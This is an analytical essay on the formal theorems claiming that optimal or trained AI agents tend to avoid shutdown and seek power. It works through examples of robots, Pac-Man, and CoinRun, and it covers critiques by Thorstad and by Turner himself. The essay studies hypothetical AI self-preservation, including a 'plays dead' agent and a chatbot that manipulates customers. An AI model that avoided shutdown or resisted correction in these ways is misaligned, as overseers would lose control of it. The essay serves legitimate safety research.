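Suppose that each career's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, that the schools themselves give no reward, and that the agent is very far-sighted. One time in three, the career that requires trade school is the best of all, and it beats the better of the two college careers by 1/4 on average. The other two times, the best career is a college one, and going to trade school first only delays it, which reduces the agent's return very slightly. On average, trade school is ahead by $1/3\times 1/4=1/12$, which is the gap between its POWER of 3/4 and the college's 2/3. But going straight to college is still better for two thirds of reward functions, even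 though the advantage is tiny. Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between the mean and the median.

POWER and optimality agree at a fork where the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The robot's choice between Off and Hall is such a fork, because it can't reach the rooms after choosing Off, or reach Off after choosing Hall. College and trade school don't form one, because the college careers are still available after trade school. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

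### Cycles, ways back and chance

After the paper appeared online, some commenters objected that its theorems covered far fewer environments than the informal summaries implied. They pointed in particular to cycles, reversible actions and randomness, and the paper's final version supports these objections to different degrees.

One commenter gave the example of a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has five places where the car can stop for good, the last of which is a scrapyard that represents shutdown. At each of the first four, the car can either stay or drive on. For an average-reward agent with independent uniform rewards, the POWER of the five places is 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, so driving on always reduces it. But staying at the first place is optimal only if that place has the highest reward, which happens one time in five. Driving on is optimal with probability 4/5 there,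 3/4 at the second place and 2/3 at the third, so at each of these places the action that reduces POWER is optimal for most reward functions.

The example is a good objection to the idea that optimal agents hold on to power at every step, but it does not contradict Corollary 6.14, because only one goal in five sends the car all the way to the scrapyard. In the final version, Turner and colleagues warn that the average-reward theorem predicts where agents tend to end up, but not which actions they tend to take to get there.

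A similar answer applies to reversible actions. If the robot can visit the garden and come back, going there closes off no options, and the average-reward results do not predict whether it will go. POWER is little help either, because it barely changes as a far-sighted agent moves back and forth. By Proposition 5.5, if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. The commenters were right that this prevents many predictions about the agent's next move. The shutdown result still holds, however, because the corollary requires only another state in which the agent could settle, however many loops it can travel on the way there.

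Randomness is the most serious of the three. Turner and colleagues are formally correct that their theorems apply to environments that involve chance, but one set of options contains a copy of another only if the lists match exactly, including the probabilities. If the ghosts in *Pac-Man* always moved at random, no policy could guarantee a particular final screen except by dying at once, so nothing would match the game-over state on the left. The commenter who raised this problem added that it mostly doesn't affect the real game, where ghosts move at random only while they are unable to kill. In the final version, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, but their *Pac-Man* example doesn't include this warning.

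The result itself can fail, not just its proof. Suppose the floor in the earlier fork with two permanent rooms is slippery, so that the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the room it didn't choose. With independent uniform rewards, an average-reward robot should still go right 63% of the time, compared with 67% on a dry floor. But for 80 of the 120 reward functions in the orbit of the rewards 1111, 1110, 1100, 1000 and 0, the robot should switch off. If Off has 1110 and the rooms have 1111 and 1100, for example, aiming for the better room is worth $0.9\times1111+0.1\times1100=1109.9$ on average, slightly less than the guaranteed 1110 from switching off.

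A small amount of chance can therefore reverse the majority in some orbits, even though uniform rewards still favour staying on. Turner expected the theorems to nearly hold in environments with nearly the right symmetries, so that the majority in most orbits would still favour staying on. That seems plausible for rewards spread evenly over some range, as in the example, but it is a weaker claim than the original theorems, which cover every orbit.

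### Rewards for histories and actions

So far, every reward has depended only on the state. Agents can also have goals about how things unfold over time, or about their own actions, and including these goals changes the counts dramatically.

Imagine a robot at a control panel. It first decides whether to switch itself off. If it stays on, it presses one of four buttons at each of three steps, and a lamp shows the matching colour. If it switches off, the lamp stays dark. Suppose the robot's goal assigns an independent random value to each possible outcome.

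If only the final colour matters, there are four outcomes from staying on and one from switching off, so shutdown is best one time in five. If the whole sequence of colours matters, there are $4^3=64$ sequences from staying on and one from switching off, so shutdown is best one time in 65. But if the goal is about the sequence of button presses, and the model includes the robot's choices after it switches off even though the buttons no longer do anything, there are 64 possible sequences in each case. Shutdown is then best half the time, so there is no longer a tendency to survive.

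Turner reached the same conclusion for goals about action histories in general. Without further assumptions about such goals, optimal behaviour in a deterministic environment shows no overall tendency. The control panel example gives this result because it counts button choices made after shutdown, although a robot that is off would not normally go on choosing buttons. If the record stops at shutdown, the balance returns to 64 against 1.

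A commenter suggested a more natural case, a sales chatbot whose state includes everything written so far. If nothing can stop it from writing, each message leads to a new transcript, and every transcript has equally many continuations. With independent random rewards, POWER is the same at every stage of the conversation, and no message is better than another for most reward functions. The commenter took this as evidence against the theory, because a sufficiently capable chatbot whose reward depended on customers' payments might manipulate a customer, take over computers and stop anyone from interfering. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain such behaviour.

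Turner replied that one goal having this effect does not show that *most* goals over transcripts have it, and that realistic goals are much more structured than a random assignment of values to histories. People reward a system for things like the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football player scores, and seldom for a particular record of keystrokes. If we consider only goals that depend on what happens in the world, the tendency to keep options open can return, as it does at the control panel when the goal depends on colours instead of button presses.

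The reply is reasonable, but considering only realistic goals doesn't always strengthen the tendency. If a goal depends only on whether the robot is on or off, there are just two outcomes, and shutdown is best for half of such goals. Turner also considers a game-playing agent whose reward is a weighted sum of its resources. If all the weights are negative, the agent should throw its resources away. Swapping the weights among the resources leaves them all negative, so every reward function in that orbit favours having less.

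The pairing argument still works for a restricted set of goals if, for every goal in the set that favours shutdown, the set also includes the swapped version that favours staying on. The set of all reward functions meets this condition, but the set of goals that a developer might plausibly give an agent may not. For example, a developer might sensibly reward an agent for switching off when asked, but swapping the rewards for shutdown with those of some arbitrary other state could produce a goal that nobody would specify.

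## Whether the results extend to trained agents

Training runs for a limited time and rarely produces an optimal policy, only one that does well enough. Any goal behind that policy depends on what the agent encountered during training. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a much weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Krakovna and Kramar then used that paper's main theorem to work out what an agent would do in a new situation if we know only that its goal fits its behaviour in training.

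### Choices that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli model an agent's decision-making as a procedure that takes an input, called a parameter. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else that can be rearranged. Given a parameter, the procedure picks each outcome with some probability. For two sets of outcomes A and B, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

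The example is a simplified *Pac-Man* with three endings: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. Suppose the player's goal assigns each ending a utility of 10, 5 or 0, using each number once, and the player always brings about the ending with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the utilities.

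| Death | Cherry | Apple | Ending the player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Death has the highest utility in the top row of the table. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's gives the second row, and swapping it with the apple's instead gives the third. The bottom half of the table works the same way. Each of the two assignments that favour death therefore has its own two assignments that favour survival, so four of the six assignments favour survival.

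Theorem 3.6 generalises this to procedures that someone can redirect in $n$ different ways. Whenever a parameter makes A more likely than B, each of the $n$ rearrangements must turn it into another parameter under consideration that makes B more likely than A. Two different rearrangements must also never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points. If these conditions hold, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof counts parameters. If $k$ members of an orbit favour A, the rearrangements produce $nk$ different members that favour B.

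Ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit therefore favours B. This settles the question about multiple swaps that Turner and colleagues left open in 2021. The theorem also holds for a restricted set of goals, as long as the set includes their rearranged versions.

### Agents without a goal

A player that picks one of the three endings at random also meets the condition. It survives with probability 2/3 whatever the parameter, so no parameter makes death more likely than survival, and none needs to be redirected. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the player dies only if it is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number saves the player. Even a player that always brings about the ending with the *lowest* utility meets the condition. Like the maximiser, it survives in four of the six rows of the table.

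The condition excludes a player that always runs into the ghost, whatever its parameter, a procedure Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". But a player that always runs away from the ghost counts as retargetable under the same definition, even though changing its parameter doesn't change what it does.

The theorem therefore describes how behaviour is distributed over the possible parameters. A procedure can be retargetable towards survival even if the agent doesn't value survival, plan for it, or want anything. The random player, for example, survives more than half the time, but only because two of the three endings involve staying alive.

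### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder will keep it alive. If the player makes whichever first move has the highest reward, most ways of assigning rewards to moves will kill it, because four of the five moves are fatal. If its rewards depend on what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most assignments send it down the ladder, because a living player can reach many more screens. The prediction therefore depends on whether the procedure is retargetable over moves or over their eventual results.

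The next question is whether the player leaves the first room. Many more screens are possible outside it than inside, with different rooms, scores and collections of items. If the player always reaches the available screen with the highest reward, the theorem applies with $n$ equal to the number of screens outside divided by the number inside, rounded down.

Nobody can search every sequence of 1,000 moves, so Turner and Tadepalli turn to algorithms that learn from experience. They now base the reward only on the items the player holds at the end, with a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the rewards, so it is not retargetable away from that room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Suppose it still learns to stay in the first room and take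 the key there. If all the items have different positive rewards, the key's reward must be higher than the sword's, so swapping the two makes the algorithm leave to get the sword. (A perfect player would leave in either case, since it could end up with both.) Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, should be even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods will in general be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced methods will produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. The comparison of DQN with Go-Explore supports the first part of this, because an agent that can't carry out a complicated plan can't be redirected to one.

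But the comparison is about what a training method *could* produce if someone changed the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli note that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. A developer chooses a particular reward function for a reason. To predict what her agent will do, we need to know something about the goals that training with that function could give it.

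### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar begin with the goals that training fails to rule out. An agent visits only some states during training. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if the trained agent's action in each of those states is optimal under it. The set includes the reward function that the developers used, along with many others.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior was consistent with either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It competently pursued the wrong goal even though its training feedback had been correct.

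The definition also allows much stranger goals than these two. Since the agent never saw a level with the coin in the middle in training, a training-compatible reward function can assign any number to any state of such a level. It could give the highest reward for jumping into the first pit. CoinRun is good evidence that training does not fully determine an agent's goal. It is also weak evidence that the goal an agent ends up with is not random, since this agent kept doing something closely related to what had worked before.

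### The swap in a new building

Suppose developers train the robot from the fork in one building, then deliver it to another. It starts in a lobby it has never seen. One door leads to a cupboard where the robot will switch off, and others lead to rooms that are also new to it. Krakovna and Kramar call this kind of situation the shutdown setting. Training gave the robot no rewards for any state in the new building, so we can rearrange the rewards of those states and still have a reward function that fits the training.

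Now take a training-compatible reward function that makes it optimal to switch off in the lobby. Pick a room that the robot can reach and then return to again and again, or simply stay in. Krakovna and Kramar call such a state recurrent. Its discounted visit count is

$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=\text{room})\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the robot is in the room at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A visit at the first step counts as 1, and later visits count for less.

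Write $T$ for the reward of the shutdown state and $r$ for the reward of the room. Switching off is worth $\gamma T$, because in this model the robot collects that reward only once. Going to the room and returning as often as possible is worth at least $\gamma rV$, because no reward along the way is negative. If switching off is optimal, then $T\ge rV$. So if $V$ is greater than 1, $T$ must be greater than $r$. (The exception is when both are zero and the robot has nothing to gain either way. The proof overlooks this case.)

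After we swap the two rewards, going to the room is worth at least $\gamma TV$, while switching off is worth only $\gamma r$. Since $V>1$ and $T>r$, switching off is no longer optimal. For example, suppose $T=1$, $r=0.2$ and $V=3.87$. Leaving out the common factor $\gamma$, switching off is worth 1 before the swap and going to the room is worth about 0.77. After the swap, switching off is worth 0.2 and going to the room is worth 3.87.

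If $n$ rooms have a visit count above 1, there are $n$ such swaps. Each produces a different reward function, because each puts the largest of these rewards in a different room. Theorem 3.6 therefore applies, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals, or nine in ten when $n = 9$, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

### How patient the agent has to be

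The visit count depends on how soon the robot can reach the room and how heavily it discounts the future. If it first reaches the room at step $t$ and then stays for ever, the count is

$$V=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount rate | First reached at step 5 | At step 10 | At step 20 | Latest arrival that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 0.07 | step 8 |
| 0.9 | 6.56 | 3.87 | 1.35 | step 22 |
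| 0.99 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 82.6 | step 459 |

A room ten steps away qualifies easily at a discount rate of 0.9 but not at 0.8, where the swap may fail to change the robot's choice. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the count of any recurrent state grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1, so a patient enough agent has a swap for every recurrent state it can reach.

Rooms that the robot can revisit regularly but not stay in are harder to include. If it first reaches such a room at step 10 and can return only every tenth step, the count is about 0.59 at a discount rate of 0.9, which is too low, and about 9.6 at a rate of 0.99.

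The visit-count condition is much less sensitive to chance than the exact matching the 2021 theorems require. Suppose the door to the room ten steps away has a 50% chance of jamming permanently. At a discount rate of 0.9, this halves the count from 3.87 to 1.94, and the swap still works. Krakovna and Kramar's definition requires that the agent can reach recurrent states with certainty, but the inequality in the proof needs only a count above 1.

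### One payment or many

This tolerance comes largely from the assumption that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the 2021 model, the agent receives it at every step from shutdown onward, so the shutdown state also has a visit count. If the agent shuts down at the first step, that count is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at a discount rate of 0.9. This is the highest count any state can have, because the agent is in that state at every step.

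The robot's choice can depend on whether the reward for shutdown counts once or at every step. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the robot can either switch off now or go to a room that it first reaches at step 10 and stay there. Shutdown has a reward of 1, the room 0.5 and everything else 0. If the shutdown reward counts once, switching off is worth 1 and going to the room is worth 1.94, so the robot stays on. It also stays on if the two rewards are swapped, because the values are then 0.5 and 3.87. If the shutdown reward counts at every step, switching off is worth 10 and going to the room is still worth 1.94, so the robot switches off. It also switches off after the swap, when the values are 5 and 3.87.

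The difference is just as large when we average over many goals. Suppose that each room is one step from the lobby, that the robot can stay in any of them, and that each reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If shutdown pays for ever, it is best with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 50% with one room and 10% with nine. If it pays once and the discount rate is 0.9, its reward has to be more than ten times that of the best room. The probability of this is

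$$\int_0^1\left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^n dx=\frac{1}{10^n(n+1)},$$

or 5% with one room and one in ten billion with nine.

The guarantee of nine in ten is therefore a worst case. Goals that put all the reward on a single state meet it exactly, because the reward can go on the shutdown state or any of the nine rooms, and the robot switches off only when it is on the shutdown state. For rewards spread evenly over a range, assuming that the robot is rewarded only once nearly rules out shutdown.

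Without that assumption, the bound of $n/(n+1)$ still holds for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, as it did for the permanent rooms in the 2021 model. The single payment extends the bound to ordinary discount rates, distant rooms, and rooms that the agent visits only occasionally.

Whether rewards should stop at shutdown or continue afterwards depends on the agent's goal. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels delivers none after it switches off, so it makes sense to stop the rewards there. If its goal is instead that a certain door stays locked, the door may stay locked after the robot is off, and a reward at every later step represents this better. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their arguments to cover a very wide range of goals, and no single convention for shutdown suits all of those goals.

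### Rewards below zero

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. This assumption would make little difference in the 2021 model, where every policy collects rewards over the same total discounted time. Subtracting 1 from every reward there lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it changes no choice. But when shutdown gives a reward only once, a policy that leads to shutdown collects fewer rewards than one that continues. Subtracting 1 from every reward then lowers the value of the shutdown policy by less, which can change which policy is best.

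Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 1, and the robot can move in one step to a room with a reward of 0.5 and stay there. At a discount rate of 0.9, and again ignoring the common factor, the room is worth 5 and switching off is worth 1. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the room worth −5 and switching off worth 0, so a robot that preferred to stay on now prefers to switch off.

If every reward in the new building lies between −1 and −0.5, the robot's total reward is at most −5 if it stays on for ever and at least −1 if it switches off at once. Shutdown is therefore better however the rewards are swapped. Developers who want a robot to finish a task quickly may well create this situation by giving it a small penalty for each step.

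*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains a similar result for universal agents, which are theoretical models of an all-purpose learner. Death is equivalent to a state with zero reward in these models, and agents seek it if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive. Assuming that rewards are nonnegative therefore assumes part of the conclusion, because an extra step of operation then never reduces the agent's total reward.

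### Old states and new ones

The theorem also requires a shift between training and deployment so large that the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The swap can then change the reward of every state ahead of the agent. But this requirement seems stronger than the proof needs. If the robot could walk back to the old building, the old rooms could no longer be used in swaps, but swaps with the new rooms would still work.

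Movement in the other direction causes more trouble. Suppose the old building has a door to the new lobby, and the robot never opened that door in training. It stayed where it was and earned a reward of 1 at every step, worth 9 at a discount rate of 0.9. Beyond the door, the shutdown state has a reward of 5 and every other state has 0. Going through the door and shutting down would be worth $0.81\times5=4.05$, which is less than 9, so staying put was optimal and this reward function is consistent with what the robot did in training.

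If we swap the 5 with the reward of a room next to the lobby that the robot could stay in forever, going through the door becomes worth $0.81\times5/0.1=40.5$. A robot with this goal would have opened the door during training. The robot didn't, so the swapped reward function is outside the training-compatible goal set and the proof can't use it.

The problem disappears if we judge the fit only by the rewards the agent received in training, which is how Krakovna and Kramar justify the step. It also disappears if nothing connects the old states to the new ones, as with separate levels of a video game. But many agents will work in one continuous world. The options such an agent passed up during training are some evidence about its goal, at least if it knew what it was passing up.

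### From a set of goals to a forecast

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely, so that they can turn a share of possible goals into a probability for one agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this assumption Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward and rejects it because agents apply what they have learned to new cases that resemble old ones. He also notes that "equally likely" needs further definition when there are infinitely many reward functions. One option is to limit the rewards to a finite list of values.

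The proof can manage with less than a uniform draw. It is enough that a goal that favours shutdown is no more likely than any of its $n$ swapped versions. If training makes it up to $k$ times as likely as each of them, the agent still avoids shutdown with probability at least

$$\frac{n}{n+k},$$

again leaving ties aside. With nine rooms, a ninefold bias towards shutdown reduces the guarantee from 90% to 50%, and a hundredfold bias reduces it to about 8%. Developers who deliberately train an agent to switch off when they ask might hope for a bias of that size, but the theorem has nothing to contribute on whether they would get one.

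The forecast also requires that the agent has a goal. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal to be an internal representation of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, and they list its existence among the assumptions that future work should examine. Tarsney objects that this family of theorems assumes the agent maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. In his own framework, agents can assign any utilities to final outcomes, but they still maximise expected utility.

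Krakovna and Kramar's proof also assumes throughout that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a place it has never seen, but their closing list omits this assumption. The robot must know that there is a good room ten steps away and be able to find it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how AI agents treat human attempts to override them, describes the result as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training without removing it. If anything, this understates the idealisation, because the result still assumes optimality too. Theorem 3.6 could cover a less competent agent, but someone would first have to show that the swaps redirect such an agent.

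### What the agent avoids

Krakovna and Kramar's paper has "power-seeking" in its title, but its theorem shows only that the agent avoids shutdown, meaning that its next action is not the one that leads to shutdown. No one in the model asks the agent to switch off or tries to make it do so.

The agent may not stay on for long. Suppose the shutdown state has by far the highest reward in the new building, say 1, and the robot can still get to the cupboard from the room next door. At a discount rate of 0.9, delaying shutdown by one step reduces the value of that reward by a tenth. If the room next door has a reward above 0.1, the robot will visit it first and then switch off, which counts as avoiding shutdown in the theorem.

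Others have cited the result for much broader claims. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of a common method for training language models on people's judgements, cites it along with several other works for the statement that "RL agents have an incentive to seek power when possible". The review adds that a question-answering model trained this way would have an incentive to influence people so as to avoid difficult topics. The result is a theorem about one shutdown action in an unfamiliar state, so it gives these claims hardly any support, though they may be true.

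Thorstad also points out that an argument about catastrophe based on the theorem would have to show that situations like the shutdown setting are common and that they involve behaviour that leads to catastrophe. Krakovna and Kramar do not argue for either claim.

### When deployment resembles training

Krakovna later returned to the subject without assuming a large shift between training and deployment. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a similar one. Reversing the direction of the earlier theorem, they start with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and look for conditions under which that behaviour lasts.

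Their first result, Theorem 5.7, concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum reaches shutdown in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum reaches shutdown in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Similarity depends on the rewards in the two environments and on where each action leads, including its later effects.

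The theorem also requires that no other state in the new environment closely resemble shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show what can happen without this condition, using an agent that "plays dead". They add a state in which the agent receives almost no reward and nearly always stays put, but from which it can return to activity with a small probability at each step. If that probability is one in a thousand, the agent lies dormant for about a thousand steps on average and then becomes active again. The new environment is almost indistinguishable from the old one by their measure, yet the near-optimal policies never shut down.

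Despite its sinister name, the example describes a faulty off switch more than an agent that evades a working one. In the formal construction, every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the dormant state, so the agent cannot shut down even if it would be better off doing so. The example does show that a test can fail to distinguish this environment from the original, because the two look the same from outside for a long time.

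The guarantee is also a fairly weak form of safety. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist at first. They add that giving every action a $1/N$ chance of causing shutdown would make an environment count as safe, but this would hardly solve the problem. The theorem assumes that the reward function is known, so it does not help with an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose goal differed from the one its developers intended.

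Gunter and colleagues designed their second result with language models in mind. A state consists of the model's internal representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot see. An action is the next piece of text the model produces, and the policy is the model itself. They prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as deployment inputs move away from those in testing. Because the result needs no reward function and assumes nothing about goals or optimality, it comes closer than the other theorems to the systems people use today. However, the changes it permits may be too small to matter in practice.

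## What a count of possible goals says about one agent

The theorems sort possible reward functions into those that favour staying on and those that favour shutdown. To predict what one trained agent will do, we also have to know how likely it is to end up with each of them. If the possible goals form a finite list, and we ignore ties, the prediction is a sum:

$$P(\text{stays on})=\sum_R P(R\mid\text{training})\times\mathbf{1}[\text{staying on is optimal under }R]$$

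The theorems are about the last term, which is 1 if staying on is optimal and 0 if it isn't. The probability in front of it depends on the developers, the training data and the learning algorithm, none of which appear in the 2021 model. Counting the members of an orbit gives the right answer if training is equally likely to produce each of them.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They explain in a footnote that "votes" and "most" weight every member of an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion section, they write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that does not favour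 bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers that the paper does not prove.

### Splitting and merging states

Even with equal weights, the result depends on what we count as a separate state. For the average-reward robot that can settle in Off, Workshop or Garden, shutdown was best one time in three when we drew each state's reward independently.

Now suppose each room has three lamps that the robot can turn on or off, and the model records which are on. Each room becomes eight states, so there are 16 ways for the robot to stay on. If the model also recorded which of 16 cupboard shelves the robot chose to be on when it switched off, there would be 16 ways to switch off too.

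| What the model distinguishes | Ways to be off | Ways to stay on | Shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on and off | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The two rooms | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| The rooms and their lamps | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| The rooms, their lamps and the shelves | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The building and the robot are the same in every row. The percentages change because each state's value is drawn independently, so two lamp settings in one room are expected to differ in value as much as two different rooms. Suppose instead that we draw a separate value evenly between 0 and 1 for Off and for each room, and that the lamps add at most 0.01 to a room's value. Shutdown is then best at least 32% of the time, however many lamps there are. So before we count states, we have to decide which differences between them are likely to matter for the agent's goal.

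*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no single answer until we know how the chord is chosen. Similarly, to say how likely an AI is to have a particular kind of goal, we need to know how training works.

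### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this sensitivity into an argument against inferring shutdown avoidance from the theorems. It has four steps.

1. The inference relies on the fact that the model represents shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself, while the agent has more options elsewhere.
2. Developers could replace that state with a large network of states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can get from any of them to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.
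3. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either of the other rooms. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as going to either room, for most reward functions.
4. Anyone who concludes from the theorem that agents will tend to avoid shutdown should therefore also conclude that they will tend to enter Dreamland and stay there.

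Suppose the robot can settle in any of Dreamland's 98 states, in the workshop, or in the garden. If the rewards for these 100 states are drawn independently from the same distribution, a robot that maximizes average reward over time will choose Dreamland in 98% of draws.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But an argument that AI threatens humanity's existence needs a threat that is hard to remove, and developers could remove this one by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But if it is right, replacing one shutdown state with a large network makes little difference to behaviour, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single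 state.

A delivery robot seems unlikely to abandon its parcels for 98 ways of counting sheep, so the second answer is better. It may weaken the defender's case less than Thorstad suggests. If agents value states for certain features, we can count combinations of those features instead of states. Dreamland would then count as one outcome or a handful, while the world outside might still contain many outcomes that differ in ways that could matter to a goal. The tendency to stay on could therefore remain under such a count. But the defender would need an account of which features matter to trained agents, and the theorems don't contain one. As Thorstad (2024) put it in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, we would have to enter into "substantive discussions of how agents evaluate states".

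### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's other argument is about swapping the values an agent assigns to different states, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on how to divide the world into states. He imagines an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in a room on the left, 1 to each of two states in a room on the right, and 0 to everything else. This agent will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right, it will go right instead.

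1. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. What it would do with other values therefore tells us little directly about what it will do.
2. The rearranged values could still matter if the agent might easily have had them. Then it would be a matter of luck that this agent favours shutdown. A slightly different design or training environment could have produced one that avoids it, and developers who trained many agents should expect many to avoid it.
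3. The model represents neither learning nor training, so it gives us no way to tell whether the agent could easily have had the rearranged values.
4. Intelligent agents that are fairly good at learning values, and that developers train in reasonably well-chosen environments, often could not easily have had them.

He illustrates the last step with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her, and perhaps some people have values like that. But he does not think he could easily have been one of them, even with different genes, parents and upbringing.

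Thorstad then adds two more options, blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and helping gets the highest value in only six. A crime now has the highest value in three quarters of the assignments, compared with half before, and with 99 possible crimes the share would be 99%. But adding crimes to the list makes him hardly any more likely to harm the old lady.

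In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also considers an agent that is uncertain about its own rewards. The agent already accounts for this uncertainty when it works out which action has the highest expected reward, so it has no further reason to consider how the rewards might have been rearranged.

The street-crossing example shows that the number of bad options can be irrelevant to what someone does. It is convincing partly because people are taught about robbery as they grow up. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about states unlike anything in training, for which an agent may have learned nothing comparable.

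Thorstad's conclusion about AI also concerns an easier choice than the one in the theorems. He argues that a superintelligent agent with imperfect moral learning would still reliably judge that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but most of the alternatives to shutdown in these models are nothing like disempowering humanity. For example, a robot with decent values could prefer tidying the workshop to switching itself off.

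He has some evidence that AI systems learn what people care about. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This suggests that training on human writing makes some permutations of human values much less likely than others, at least in what a model says. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task with real consequences.

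### Turner's later view

By 2024, Turner had become a critic of counting arguments. In the post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," citing his two papers on power-seeking. He regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving such theorems.

He blamed this on the belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. In most modern methods, he argued, reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and it need not become the network's goal. If he is right, a list of reward functions may not be a list of the goals an agent could have, and there would be reason to doubt the count even if training favoured no reward function over another.

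Turner's post is narrower than its title suggests. He mainly argues against the idea that language models will start to scheme, pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, even if nobody trains them to pursue goals. He was writing about models that learn to predict text and are then lightly trained on human feedback, and he explicitly set aside systems that developers train to be autonomous agents.

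One commenter asked about a model trained for an extremely long time by reinforcement learning, with rewards for real outcomes, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all sorts of situations. Turner agreed that such training might be dangerous, because it could well produce an agent, perhaps one with wide-ranging aims, but it still wasn't obvious to him that this would lead to disaster by default. Another commenter wondered whether the training of GPT-4 and Claude 3 still counted as light, since it probably included a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Turner gave up the count of possible goals as evidence, which leaves his proofs unaffected, but he did not predict that trained agents would never seek power.

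### A network that learns to add

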